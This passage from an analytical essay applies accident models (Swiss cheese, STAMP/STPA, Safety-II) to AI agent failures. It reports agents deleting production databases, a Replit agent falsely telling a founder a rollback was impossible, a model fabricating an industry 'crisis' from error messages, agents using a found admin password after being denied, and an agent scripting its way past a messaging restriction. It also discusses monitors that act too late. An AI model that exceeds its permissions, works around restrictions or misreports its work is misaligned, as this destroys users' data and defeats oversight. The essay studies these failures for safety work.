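An empty database was hard for PocketOS's customers to miss, but other failures leave the system looking healthy. A silent failure is one whose error signal never reaches a person in a form they can act on. The signal may be in a log that nobody reads, or it may reach someone without any indication of what caused the error.

Wei Wu, an independent researcher, studied such failures in *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026). The system was Wu's personal assistant, which had been running on one Mac since early March 2026. It ran about 40 scheduled jobs, stored more than 1,100 notes, and sent Wu messages and digests. Its defences included 4,286 unit tests, which automatically test individual pieces of code, and 827 governance checks, which test whether the whole system obeys its declared rules.

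Between 9 April and 2 June, Wu recorded 22 incidents in which something had failed while every automatic indicator stayed green. Some involved several silent failures, for a total of at least 28. Wu sorted the incidents by how the error escaped notice:

| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A. Quirks of the environment | 1, plus 6 lesser events | A text tool stopped at a malformed character, which killed a monitoring script for seven days |
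| B. Wrong design assumptions | 4 | A component looked for a file in three wrong places, then ran without its filter for five days |
| C. Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | An alert read only "502: Bad Gateway" because three programs in turn had dropped the cause, an exhausted quota |
| D. Fabrication | 4 | A model turned error messages into a false industry report |
| E. Missed steps and blind diagnosis | 8 | A finished and tested job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

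In the class B example, a large number of tests missed a simple fault. Tests covered the code that looked for the file, but they placed their sample files using the same wrong assumption as the code about where it would be.

Wu also divided the causes of nearly every incident into three layers. The trigger is the event that sets off the failure, the amplifier is the design flaw that spreads it, and the concealer is whatever hides it from people. Wu does not cite Reason, but the amplifiers and concealers are latent conditions. Wu advises engineers to fix these two layers because triggers are endless, which resembles Reason's advice. In one incident, Wu added a missing line of code in one place, and two days later an automatic tool introduced the same omission in eight scripts.

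The concealer is a useful addition to Reason's scheme because it determines how long a failure lasts. PocketOS had a trigger and several amplifiers, but nothing hid the result. Wu says failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, although one outage in the collection lasted only nine hours. Railway's new 48-hour delay would not help if nobody noticed a deletion for a week. Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days and weekly ones for 27, so after 60 days only a monthly backup would be left.

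The 13-hour silence began when an agent, after dealing with an alert, recorded that the task was complete in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The agent used the file for notes, but the surrounding software reserved that name for instructions. Text in the file switched the model into a mode in which it answered every message with a fixed acknowledgement. Another component removed these acknowledgements before delivery, so the user received nothing. The agent had created a latent condition, and Wu's remedy was to stop the agent's file tools from writing to reserved files.

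The 60-day silent failure was in a backup to an external drive, and it lasted longer than the eight-week study. If the main disk had failed during that time, the owner would not have had the backup.

### How an error message became news

The four incidents in class D are the most unusual. In an ordinary silent failure the error disappears, but in these a model wrote it up as believable prose. Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible".

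One incident began in a nightly job that searched about 290 notes for common themes. A model extracted what it could from the notes, and a second step combined the results. One note contained a malformed character from a web page. The program that wrote the request to the model stopped partway through, and the truncated request failed with the error "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".

The job's logging function wrote its diagnostic messages to standard output instead of a log. The next program collected its data from standard output, so the error messages went into the store where the extracted themes should have been. In the second step, the model received these messages with an instruction to find connections across fields. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had not happened (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), and the system sent this to the user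 as a routine digest.

In Wu's terms, the malformed character was the trigger and the misdirected logging was the amplifier. The concealer was arguably the lack of any check that the second step had received real themes, together with the model's fluent writing, which made the digest look normal. Wu added several defences, the most important of which was one short instruction in the script that sent the diagnostic messages to the separate error channel.

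Wu argues that the model behaved as its developers had trained it to, and that the real fault lay in the text it received. This is persuasive as advice on what to repair first. But the model was also a barrier that failed, because replying that its input contained only error messages would have stopped the false story. Wu's defences reflect this, since their last layer is instructions to the model not to invent facts.

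In another class D incident, the system saved one of its own alerts in the chat history. Thirty-six minutes later, the user asked an unrelated question, and the model replied with instructions for changing the Mac's security settings. The user saw nothing recognisable as an error, and a user who trusted the reply might have made the Mac less secure.

### Checks that pass without checking

A barrier that normally outputs "pass" can fail unnoticed for months. A program ran Wu's governance checks by reading short pieces of code from a configuration file. For 67 checks, the code was stored under a different field name from the one the program read, so the program ran an empty string, got no error and reported a pass.

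The 67 checks were about 8% of the final 827. Wu gives the duration as "months", though the assistant had been running for only about three. In the Swiss cheese model, these checks were holes from the start, but any count of the system's defences included them.

Before relying on a new check, Wu deliberately broke the rule it was meant to enforce to see whether the check failed. One new check passed anyway, which exposed the fault in the program. The same kind of test applies to the backups at PocketOS, where deleting a volume of dummy data and trying to restore it would have revealed the problem in an afternoon.

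Other parts of the system produced false reassurance in similar ways. A summary program counted failed checks but ignored crashed ones, so it reported that all rules held when some checks had not finished. During the 60 days of failed backups, macOS was denying both the backup job and Wu's investigative tools access to the drive. The tools returned empty output, which the system recorded as normal, and Wu ruled out six explanations before finding the access denials in the operating system's log.

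Three alarms failed during a nine-hour outage. A filter for quiet hours suppressed both alert channels, including the one for emergencies. A second program recorded a warning without sending it, and a restart script reported success without checking whether anything had restarted. Wu describes the alarms as independent, but at least the two alert channels shared a filter.

Wu estimates that people found about 70% of the failures by reading the system's output, often after noticing something such as a digest that looked shallow or an analysis that had not arrived the day before. Unit tests found almost none, largely because of how Wu chose the incidents, since anything the tests caught never became a silent failure. The 70% figure is also rough and comes from an unusually attentive owner, who set aside half an hour a week to read output. A company with thousands of users might learn of such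 failures from complaints or not at all.

### Finding the faults beforehand

Partway through the study, Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the governance checks in place before each one could not have caught it, although there was partial warning in two cases. Wu judged that the checks added afterwards would at least half prevent the same kind of failure from recurring in 13 of the 15 cases (87%). Wu concluded that an audit prevents old failures from returning but does not predict new ones.

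The study's selection criteria almost guaranteed the 0%, so it is weak evidence against Reason's hypothesis that inspectors can find pathogens before an accident. The study included an incident only if it had happened while the automatic indicators were green, which excluded any fault that the checks had caught in time. The 0% therefore doesn't measure how many other failures the checks prevented. The 87% is a judgement by the people who built the new checks, not a count of recurrences that the checks blocked.

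In 12 of the 15 cases, the fault was of a kind that the audit had never considered. This is stronger evidence against Reason's hypothesis than the more prominent figure. Using the existing checks more diligently would not have helped, because none of them covered these faults. A list of specific checks cannot provide the general indicators that Reason wanted.

Still, inspection had some successes in the study. Sabotage revealed the 67 empty checks without an accident to prompt the search. Wu also staged 16 failures, ten copied from past incidents and six aimed at suspected blind spots. The defences did not stop all 16 on the first attempt, so the exercise revealed holes that Wu could close before they did any damage. Wu also added a program that compares the jobs the system is supposed to run with those it does run, which should catch a forgotten schedule entry for any job.

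It is uncertain how far these findings apply elsewhere. The data come from one system on one computer, and Wu does not expect the frequencies to hold for others. Wu and Claude built the system and wrote the incident reports together, then classified the incidents without an outside reviewer. Claude also drafted the paper. The data exclude failures that nobody has noticed yet, so some failures may have gone undetected for longer than 60 days. These limits do little to weaken the individual accounts, since one example is enough to show that 67 checks can pass while doing nothing.

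Adding more checks can also cause incidents. The program that compared planned jobs with actual ones could also correct differences, and it caused three incidents by repeatedly creating duplicate schedule entries. Reason had expected elaborate defences to hide problems from the people in charge, but this one created new problems. Wu now tries to retire an existing mechanism before adding another. Incidents became less frequent in the five weeks after this rule took effect, though Wu cautions that other changes may explain the decline.

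## Objections to the picture of an accident as a line through holes

The PocketOS deletion and the failures in Wu's assistant both fit Reason's categories, but accidents can fit a model's categories even when the model is wrong about how they happen. Criticism of the Swiss cheese model grew in the 2000s. Larouzee and Le Coze divide it into arguments that the picture misrepresents accidents and arguments that it is too generic to be of much use.

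### Accidents that loop back

In 2004 the Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel sorted accident models into three classes:

- **Simple linear models** explain an accident as the end of a series of events. Prevention means removing one of the causes.
- **Complex linear models**, also called epidemiological models, explain it as a combination of unsafe acts and latent conditions. Prevention means strengthening the defences.
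- **Systemic models** explain it by causes and effects that act on each other as the system changes.

Hollnagel classed the Swiss cheese model as complex linear because its arrow runs one way through the holes. Sidney Dekker, another safety researcher, argued in 2006 that such a picture encourages people to think of a system as separable parts, improve those parts one at a time, and neglect how the whole behaves.

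Coding agents can create a loop that the arrow through the slices can't show. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied how an AI developer might use a coding agent internally. The agent writes code, a developer submits it, and the agent later reads it as context for its next task. Over months, the project's tests come to reflect the agent's own judgement, so its biases can end up in the tests, a slice that is supposed to catch them. Carlucci and colleagues derived this loop from public documents and have not observed it in a company.

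Larouzee and Le Coze defend Reason by pointing to his earlier drawings, which included feedback and a direct route from managers' decisions to the barriers. They also call the model systemic in a different sense, because it includes senior decision-makers, whose influence is harder to see in Rasmussen's and Hollnagel's pictures. The earlier drawings show that Reason did not overlook feedback, but they are a weaker defence of the 2000 drawing, which is the one people use.

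Dekker also linked the model to Newton's third law of motion, which he took to imply that every effect has an equal cause. He objected that great disasters can grow out of small things in normal work. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, replies that Newton's law about actions and reactions does not imply that causes and effects are equal. Reason's model also doesn't require a large hole for a large loss. For example, a token left in the wrong file is a small oversight, but it left PocketOS without recent data for a weekend.

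### Dominoes and independent barriers

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, dismissed the Swiss cheese model in 2011 as another version of the domino model, which H. W. Heinrich introduced in a 1931 book on industrial accidents. Heinrich's five dominoes were social environment and ancestry, a person's faults, an unsafe act or mechanical hazard, the accident, and the injury. When the first falls, it knocks down all the others.

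Hopkins rightly answers that Heinrich's domino model and Reason's model use opposite ideas of cause. In Heinrich's model, the fall of the first domino is sufficient to bring down the last. In Reason's, each barrier's failure is necessary for an accident but not sufficient, and if one barrier fails, the next will normally hold. Heinrich's account did not fit the domino picture, because he admitted that people with faults may not act unsafely and that a person may fall without being injured.

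Leveson also objects that the model assumes independent barriers, which is harder to answer. Hopkins concedes in a footnote that barriers are often not fully independent, and that the collapse of one sometimes causes the rest to collapse. He adds that "this is not the fault of the model". But in those cases the barriers behave like dominoes, and Reason's slices look the same whether or not the barriers are independent. A diagram of Claude Code would show the agent's trained refusals and the classifier as two slices, although both depend on Claude models.

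Critics also object that the model treats failure as random. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), an article on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, repeats this objection. Some of the model's users do describe it this way, but in Hopkins's view major accidents happen because barriers that should have been in place were missing, usually for organisational reasons.

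Larouzee and Le Coze suspect that some critics had commercial motives, since a consultant with a new method benefits if the old one looks obsolete. But Reason and Wreathall ran a consulting business too, so the same suspicion applies to them.

### Accidents as inadequate control

Leveson's alternative is the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) explain in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. In this model, a system is safe while it stays within limits called safety constraints, and an accident happens when whatever should keep it there fails to do so.

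The basic unit is a control loop. A controller, which can be a person, a program or an organisation, sends control actions to a process and receives feedback about the result. It chooses its actions using a process model, which is its picture of the process's current state. A thermostat fixed above a radiator will switch off the heating while the room is still cold. The thermostat, boiler and radiator all work, but the feedback misrepresents the room's temperature. Leveson's followers stress such cases because a search for broken parts would find none.

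System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) uses this idea to look for hazards before an accident. It has four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards, which here means states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw the controllers, their control actions and the feedback they receive.
3. Ask how each control action could be unsafe. It might be missing when needed, present when not needed, badly timed, or too long or short.
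4. Work out scenarios that would explain each unsafe action, such as delayed feedback or a wrong process model.

STPA is laborious. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), a system with only 5 components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios.

Hopkins considers Leveson's approach very similar to Reason's. Both look beyond the operator to the organisation. But an analyst using the Swiss cheese model starts by listing safeguards, while one using Leveson's method, STPA, starts by listing commands and asking what information the sender of each one has.

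### PocketOS as a control loop

At least three controllers had a part in the PocketOS deletion, and each seems to have acted on a wrong picture of the system.

| Controller | Control action | Process model | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coding agent | Deleted the volume | The volume belonged only to staging | Which environments used the volume |
| Crane | Stored the token where the agent could find it | The token could only manage domains | A warning about the token's authority |
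| Railway's API | Erased the volume immediately | Any request with a valid token was intentional | Confirmation from the owner |

The agent's entry is the least certain because it relies on the confession. The others have better support. Crane wrote that he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. Abdelwahab explained that the API treated the request exactly as it would one from an automated deployment script.

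No part of this system broke, since the token was valid and the API carried out a valid request as its designers intended. In Reason's model, the token's authority and the instant deletion are two holes. Viewing the system as a control loop also shows that both were dangerous because someone lacked information, which suggests a different kind of repair. For example, the API could show the caller which environments use a volume before deleting it.

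The loop also accounts for time. The deletion was over before Crane could react, so any order to stop it would have come too late. Railway's new delay gives people time to act, but if it were drawn as another slice, it would look the same as a rule in the agent's instructions.

The feedback after the deletion was also wrong, because Railway's dashboard made the backups look unavailable. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes a similar error at SaaStr in July 2025. A Replit agent deleted the company's production database and told the founder that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked.

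In a third case, from February 2026, a coding agent at DataTalks.Club used an infrastructure tool whose process model was a file on disk listing which machines and databases exist. The file was out of date, and the agent's command deleted the production database along with its automated snapshots.

The slices are still the better picture of how these companies got their data back. As Kaya and colleagues point out, the agent's instructions failed in all three cases, and a layer that the agent could not reach saved the data. At DataTalks.Club, that layer was a snapshot that Amazon's support staff held internally. An engineer who only corrected process models might not think to keep such a copy.

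### What STPA has found in AI agents

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapted STPA to a calendar agent that can list events, change events and send email. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and, although all three tools work correctly, reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues.

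Doshi and colleagues listed the people affected, asked what each of them values, and turned each value into a loss. They arrived at two requirements. The agent must promptly tell everyone invited about a change, and its emails must not contain private information unless the user agrees. An email sent to meet the first requirement can violate the second, and someone checking the tools one by one could easily miss this.

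They then turned the requirements into rules that software outside the model would enforce on each tool call, such as blocking private data from reaching the email tool. A program searched a formal model of the system for sequences of steps that would leak private data. It quickly found some without the rules. With the rules in place it found none, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. But the search covered only sequences of limited length in a simplified model, not a working agent, and the rules are useless if an event carries the wrong privacy label.

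Carlucci and colleagues' study of internal coding agents models three controllers: a safety team, a software engineer and the agent itself. One unsafe control action it identifies is the safety team shutting down the agent only after it has done harm. This could happen because the company takes too long to decide or because the warning arrives late. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring that reviews a session after it has finished, so the company may have merged the agent's code before the monitor's score arrives. A diagram of slices would show the monitor and the shutdown command in place, but not that they acted too late.

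A related method, which checks published plans for gaps, showed that a developer's public documents name someone who can expand the developer's use of a model but nobody who can reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues note that someone may have the authority to reduce it without being named publicly.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that help engineers with hazard analysis. It identifies hazards such as unlogged model calls and reports emailed with validation errors still unresolved. The unresolved errors resemble Wu's silent failures, since a check can find a fault without stopping anything.

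These studies show that STPA can find hazards that involve no broken part. They don't show that it finds more than a careful review of the barriers would, because neither Doshi and colleagues nor Carlucci and colleagues used both methods on the same agent. Carlucci and colleagues warn that other analysts would draw the controllers differently and find different hazards.

### Defences that wear away together

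Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer whose work on human error influenced Reason, described how organisations move towards danger without deciding to. People under pressure to save money and effort keep adjusting how they work. Most shortcuts do no visible harm because other defences remain, so nobody notices how little margin is left. Eventually the organisation is so close to the boundary of safe operation that an ordinary variation can cause an accident. Dekker calls this process "drift".

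If Rasmussen is right, the same pressure enlarges the holes in every slice, so an accident requires much less coincidence than the Swiss cheese picture suggests.

Some people who build software agents describe this pressure openly. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) quotes one interviewee as saying that everyone knows the danger, but "for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed". Agents may also apply pressure. Another interviewee described an agent that spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a vulnerability and bypassed a restriction on broadcasting messages.

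Carlucci and colleagues describe how drift could affect several safeguards at once. They used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which Hollnagel devised to trace how ordinary variations in different activities combine. Over some months, a company might grant more and more exceptions to its permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught a real problem, and keep the same review requirements while agents submit more code. Each change is reasonable in itself, but the same policies govern the developers, the agent, the reviews and the monitoring, so all four weaken together.

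Carlucci and colleagues did not have the internal data to test this prediction. They suggest measurements that could test it, such as the number and age of permission exceptions and the time between an alert and an intervention.

Reason discussed the pressure to put production before safety, and Hopkins notes that a small number of organisational causes may explain why several barriers were missing. So drift can be described in Reason's terms, as a latent condition behind many holes. But the 2000 drawing shows neither a trend over time nor a connection between slices, so it gives readers little reason to look for drift. An inspector who confirmed once that every barrier was present would not learn how fast the barriers were weakening.

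### New barriers, new faults

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are a normal result of how a system is built. When a system has many interacting parts, faults can combine in ways nobody foresaw. If the parts are also tightly coupled, the effects spread before anyone can intervene. Safety devices are parts too, so adding one creates new interactions and possibly new ways to fail.

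The program that repeatedly created duplicate schedule entries in Wu's assistant is a simple example. In a stranger one, Kaya and colleagues gave small language models a database account with limited permissions and left the password of an account with full permissions in one of the tables. In 24 of 4,032 trials, the agent read the password and used it, mostly after the database had rejected one of its operations. An agent with full permissions would not have needed the password, so limiting the account gave agents a reason to look for a way around the limits.

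This happened in only 0.6% of trials, and one model accounted for 20 of the 24 cases. By the study's main measure, the restrictions also reduced data loss on six of the eight database systems, although the reduction was clear on only two. Keeping passwords out of the agent's reach would be a better response to the new failure than giving the agent full permissions.

Reason had anticipated much of this objection. He expected complex systems to contain more pathogens, and Larouzee and Le Coze think he may have developed the idea of aligned holes from Perrow's theory. Perrow's argument is mainly an objection to the advice people often draw from the picture, which is to add another slice whenever something goes wrong.

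### A picture that people read differently

Other critics say the Swiss cheese model is too vague to apply, because each team must decide for itself what counts as a slice or a hole. HFACS, with its list of categories, was one response.

In *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (2005), Thomas Perneger tested whether professionals agreed on what the picture meant. He collected 159 usable questionnaires at a healthcare quality conference in Amsterdam and online. Respondents saw the BMJ drawing without its labels and were asked to tick every statement that matched their interpretation. Perneger analysed only the 85 who called themselves very or quite familiar with the model.

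He scored 23 statements, of which he considered 11 compatible with the model and 12 incompatible. The average score was 15.3, compared with the 11.5 he expected from random answers. This comparison overstates how well respondents did, because leaving an incompatible statement unticked counted as correct, so a person who ticked nothing would have scored 12. On average, respondents ticked 5.3 of the 11 compatible statements and 2.0 of the 12 incompatible ones.

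| Interpretation compatible with the model | Respondents who chose it |
|---|---|
| A slice is a barrier that protects patients from harm | 72% |
| A hole is a latent error | 33% |
| A hole is an unsafe act | 20% |
| The arrow is the path from hazard to harm | 48% |
| An active error appears as one of the holes | 31% |
| Plugging a hole makes the system safer | 89% |
| Adding a slice makes the system safer | 32% |

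People who said they were very familiar with the model did no better than those who were quite familiar. The low figure for adding a slice is surprising because writers on AI safety often use the picture to recommend more layers. The respondents were volunteers, the questionnaire was unvalidated, and Perneger decided which answers were compatible. Still, people who chose to take a quiz about the model probably knew it better than most of their colleagues.

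Larouzee and Le Coze reply that the model's looseness is part of its value. Engineers, managers and regulators can discuss the same drawing without first agreeing on a theory, and the model has helped move attention from individuals to organisations. Even *Hot cheese*, which proposes a replacement, attributes the model's growing use to the clarity of its metaphor.

Reason himself agreed in 2006 that the model was "irrefutable by standard scientific methods", but wrote that he had never intended it as a scientific model that could be tested this way. This is a reasonable defence of an aid to thought, but it also means that the model cannot serve as evidence. A company that uses it to argue that five imperfect checks make an agent safe is making a factual claim about how often the checks fail together, and only measurements can support that claim.

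### Where the search should stop

Every latent condition has earlier causes, so an investigator could keep tracing them back indefinitely. In 1997, three years before the BMJ paper, Reason worried that the pendulum might have "swung too far" towards causes remote from the accident in time and place. In 2004, Young and colleagues warned that investigations based on his model could become a witch-hunt for latent offenders when the main cause was ordinary human error.

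PocketOS shows how easily the search can expand. An investigator can go from the deletion to the token's authority, and then to Railway's process for creating tokens. Abdelwahab traced such problems to the company's first five years, when it built its product for engineers rather than for people who work through agents. The investigator could then ask why Railway had not changed course sooner, and go on to examine its investors and competitors.

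Hopkins grants that any accident has infinitely many causes without which it would not have happened. An injured worker would have been safe if they had stayed home that day, but knowing this is not useful. He recommends concentrating on causes that somebody can control. By that standard, the investigation should cover both Crane's choice of where to keep the token and Railway's immediate deletion. The rule narrows the search but still leaves other causes to consider, since a regulator could also have required Railway to delay the deletion.

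Analysts who use STAMP also have to choose where to stop, because every controller has other controllers above it. Barrett and colleagues left managers and regulators out of their detailed analysis, and Carlucci and colleagues stopped at the boundary of the company developing the AI. Both groups chose these limits before looking for hazards and stated them so that readers could dispute them. Investigators who use Reason's model could do the same by naming, before they begin, the organisations whose decisions they will examine.

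## Safety-II and the study of work that goes right

Reason's and Leveson's models both start from harm that has happened or could happen. Erik Hollnagel thinks this leaves out most of the evidence, because most work succeeds. He argues that investigators can't explain an occasional failure without knowing how the same work usually succeeds. He developed this argument for human workers, so it may not carry over to AI agents. But a company investigating why an agent deleted a database may also have thousands of uneventful sessions that nobody has read, and these could show how its agents usually succeed.

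### Two definitions of safety

*From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015), a white paper on healthcare, defines Safety-I as a state in which as few things as possible go wrong. With this approach, safety managers respond to an accident or an unacceptable risk by finding its cause, then removing the cause or adding a barrier. The paper defines Safety-II as a system's ability to succeed under varying conditions, so that as many things as possible go right. With Safety-II, they study everyday work and try to protect people's capacity to adjust it.

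The practical difference between Safety-I and Safety-II is which events people study. If an operation fails once in 10,000 attempts, people following Safety-I examine the one failure and ignore the 9,999 successes. The two definitions of safety differ less, because when every attempt either succeeds or fails, counting successes gives the same information as counting failures. Changes are harder to see in the count of successes, since doubling the failures only lowers it from 9,999 to 9,998.

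Hollnagel and colleagues call the Swiss cheese model the best of the more elaborate accident models, but they place it under Safety-I, along with Leveson's STAMP, because both are used to work backwards from harm to its causes.

### Why people depart from the plan

The case for Safety-II starts from the claim that nobody can fully specify a job in advance. Conditions change and written procedures lag behind, so people adjust what they do. People are often short of time or information, so their adjustments are approximate. They usually work well enough, but the same adjustments sometimes combine to cause an accident. Someone who studies only accidents will see the harm an adjustment did and may ban it, without seeing how often it kept the work going.

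Work-as-imagined is what designers, managers and regulators believe happens or should happen, while work-as-done is what actually happens. The two differed for Reason's British Rail shunters, who had to break the rule book to do their job. In *It Ain’t What You Do (But the Way That You Do It)*, Lawton (2018) now sees the doctorate she began in 1991, on why shunters broke the rules, as an early study of work-as-done. About one shunter in 1,000 died at work each year in the late 1980s, so an adjustment that the job requires can still be very dangerous.

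People also face a trade-off between efficiency and thoroughness, because time and effort spent preparing for a task are not available for doing it. The white paper mentions clinical guidelines of fifty or more pages on common complaints such as headache. An emergency doctor who read the whole guideline for every patient with a headache would have almost no time to treat anyone. Skimming it is sensible, although the doctor may one day miss something important.

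Hollnagel uses the term functional resonance for ordinary variations that reinforce one another. For example, a hospital laboratory may send its results later than usual, a nurse may hand over early, and a doctor may rely on yesterday's figures. Each often happens without harm, but together they can lead to a wrong dose. Analysts using his Functional Resonance Analysis Method list the essential activities, describe how each can vary and depend on the others, and look for ways to dampen harmful combinations or strengthen useful ones. Carlucci and colleagues applied the method to drift. Hollnagel and colleagues add that some contributing conditions, such as a nurse's headache or a quarrel between departments, will have vanished before investigators arrive.

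### Stretching before breaking

Safety-II grew out of resilience engineering, which studies how systems adapt to disturbances and keep working. David Woods of Ohio State University studies what happens when events exceed what a system was prepared for. A brittle system suddenly collapses at that point. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2016), Woods defines graceful extensibility as a system's ability to extend its capacity to adapt when surprises challenge its limits. After a mass-casualty event, for example, an emergency department might call in staff from other wards, postpone minor cases and treat patients in corridors.

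Woods calls a system saturated when current demands have used up the room for manoeuvre it would need to handle the next problem. Its responses may then fall behind as problems pile up. Systems can also break down because groups meet their own local goals while working against each other, or because people stick to an approach that no longer works. As an example of the last, Woods cites the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Before the accident, people under production pressure discounted signs that the shuttle programme was operating well outside its limits.

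Skilled adaptation can hide that a system is approaching saturation. Psych Safety's *Resilience and Precarious Success* summarises a study of a hospital pharmacy in which one man adjusted so fluently that an overstretched system looked fine from a distance. Managers saw years without a serious adverse event as evidence of safety, but that record mostly reflected how much his skill was compensating for. A count of successes would have misled them too, because they needed to see how much adaptation each success required.

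### Leveson's objections

Nancy Leveson edited a founding book of resilience engineering with Hollnagel and Woods in 2006, but she has become one of the sharpest critics of Safety-II. She wrote in *Safety III* (2020) that Safety-I has little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. Her *Safety-III* (2026) applies this argument to healthcare and gives examples of precautions taken without waiting for an accident. Hospitals sterilise equipment before anyone is infected, and aircraft designers use connectors that mechanics can't join the wrong way round.

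She is right that anticipating hazards is nothing new, and the white paper's claim that Safety-II is the proactive approach understates what earlier engineers did. But she criticizes a purely reactive version of Safety-I, while Hollnagel's version includes acting on risks identified before an accident.

Leveson also finds "goes right" too vague. A chemical plant can meet its daily quota while releasing more toxic waste, so more successes of one kind don't guarantee fewer failures of another. This is a good reason to define which outcomes count before studying successful work, particularly for software agents, whose developers usually measure task completion.

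She also doubts the value of learning from success because a long run of successes can make people overconfident. The Therac-25 radiation machine worked hundreds of times before it gave a patient a massive overdose. She cites Rasmussen's view that people often discover the boundary of safe operation only by crossing it. Her argument is persuasive against counting successes, but less so against examining them closely, since the pharmacy study found a shrinking margin without waiting for an accident.

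Hollnagel claims that things go right and wrong in the same way. Leveson says she does not understand this claim, but one of her own cases illustrates it well. A nurse behaved as she usually did, and only the circumstances had changed. She did not give a patient a certain medication before surgery. She had also left it out in similar cases, without harm, but this operation was of a new type that required it, and nobody had told her.

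The main disagreement is about how far safety should depend on people adapting. The blog post *safe by design* (2020) explains that Leveson sees this dependence as dangerous and as a sign that designers have not done their job. Resilience engineers see it as inevitable because every design is incomplete. Leveson accepts that people must sometimes handle unforeseen events, but says they need to know that something is wrong, get accurate information in time, and have some means of intervening, such as an undo button. The operators at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant were highly trained, but they lost both their information and their means of control when the tsunami flooded electrical equipment in the basement.

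### Whether Safety-II reduces harm

Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, objects that no peer-reviewed evidence shows that Safety-II or related schools reduce injuries, although their ideas have already reached regulators in Australia, Britain, the Netherlands and New Zealand. Cooper also argues that these schools offer no new practical methods for improving safety and rely on traditional ones for real problems. That may undervalue Hollnagel's method for analysing functional resonance, but having such a method doesn't show that Safety-II reduces injuries, so Cooper's main objection stands.

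Learning from failure doesn't have an impressive record in hospitals either. Carson-Stevens, Donaldson and Sheikh (2018), in *The Rise of Patient Safety-II*, note that relatively few evaluations of patient safety work show convincing reductions in harm. According to the systematic review *Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well within healthcare*, medical care harms 3% to 16% of hospital patients, and staff report far fewer errors than occur, partly because they fear blame. Lawton replies that hospitals often did Safety-I badly and lost sight of the systems thinking behind it. If so, we can infer little from its disappointing results about how Safety-I performs when done well, and in any case those results are not evidence for Safety-II.

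Advocates of Safety-II have answered some of the criticism. *Safety II professionals*, by Provan, Woods and colleagues, describes how safety staff could support "guided adaptability" instead of centralised control. This addresses the complaint that Safety-II lacks practical methods, but not the complaint that it lacks evidence. Hollnagel and colleagues had already called Safety-I and Safety-II complementary and accepted that familiar methods are adequate for most adverse events, which are relatively simple. Using traditional methods is therefore consistent with their position, but how much Safety-II adds remains unclear.

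### Agents that work around obstacles

When the PocketOS agent worked around its credential problem, it made the same kind of adjustment as a nurse who borrows a thermometer from the next ward. Improvising did harm in that session, but it also lets agents finish many tasks whose instructions are incomplete. An investigator who read only that session might forbid agents to improvise, and they would then stop whenever a file was missing.

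Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, examined successful runs as well as failures. Roig read 900 runs by hand, 30 chosen at random for each combination of three models and ten types of task involving files, text, spreadsheets and databases. In one task, the agent had to create two files in a directory, but the instructions did not mention that the directory did not exist. The agent could succeed by checking first, by guessing that it had to create the directory, or by trying to create a file and recovering from the error. All three are the sort of adjustment that Hollnagel describes.

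Roig found four recurring patterns of failure:

- The agent acted before checking, for example by guessing how a database was organised.
- It substituted a plausible alternative for something that was missing.
- Irrelevant data misled it.
- It lost control of its own work under load, producing malformed tool calls or repeating itself.

The substitutions support Hollnagel's claim that success and failure have a common source. They come from the agent's readiness to fill gaps, which also helps it deal with the missing directory. Guessing how a database is organised also looks like trading thoroughness for efficiency, since it saves a query. Malformed tool calls fit his claim less well. They look like ordinary malfunctions, and the usual remedy of finding and fixing the fault seems adequate.

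### How well an agent knows the local situation

Safety-II treats workers' adjustments as trustworthy largely because workers know local conditions better than whoever wrote the procedure. Agents have only part of this advantage. An agent can read more of a company's code in ten minutes than a new employee could in a week. But a long-serving engineer may remember that deleting a test volume once broke the live site, while an agent starting a new session won't know this unless somebody wrote it down where the agent will look.

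An agent's local knowledge therefore depends on how regularly it checks. The three models in Roig's study ranged from 58.5% to 92.2% accuracy on the full benchmark, with DeepSeek V3.1 scoring highest. Roig credits its reliability mainly to reinforcement learning late in its training, because the older DeepSeek V3 has the same architecture and scored lower. Size mattered less, since Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters, did only slightly better on some tasks than Granite 4 Small, with 32 billion. All three models date from 2025 and ran without extended reasoning, so newer agents may check more often.

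### Whether an agent can sense a shrinking margin

A household robot can bring the right cup to the right table after one attempt or after twelve, and a success rate treats the two alike. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) measured the difference on 400 simulated household tasks, using ten methods for planning and correcting a robot's actions. Its measure of recovery cost is

$$C_{\text{rec}}=\frac{1}{W}\sum_{t=t_d}^{t_r}\frac{\Delta\tau_t}{\tau^*_t}\,g_t$$

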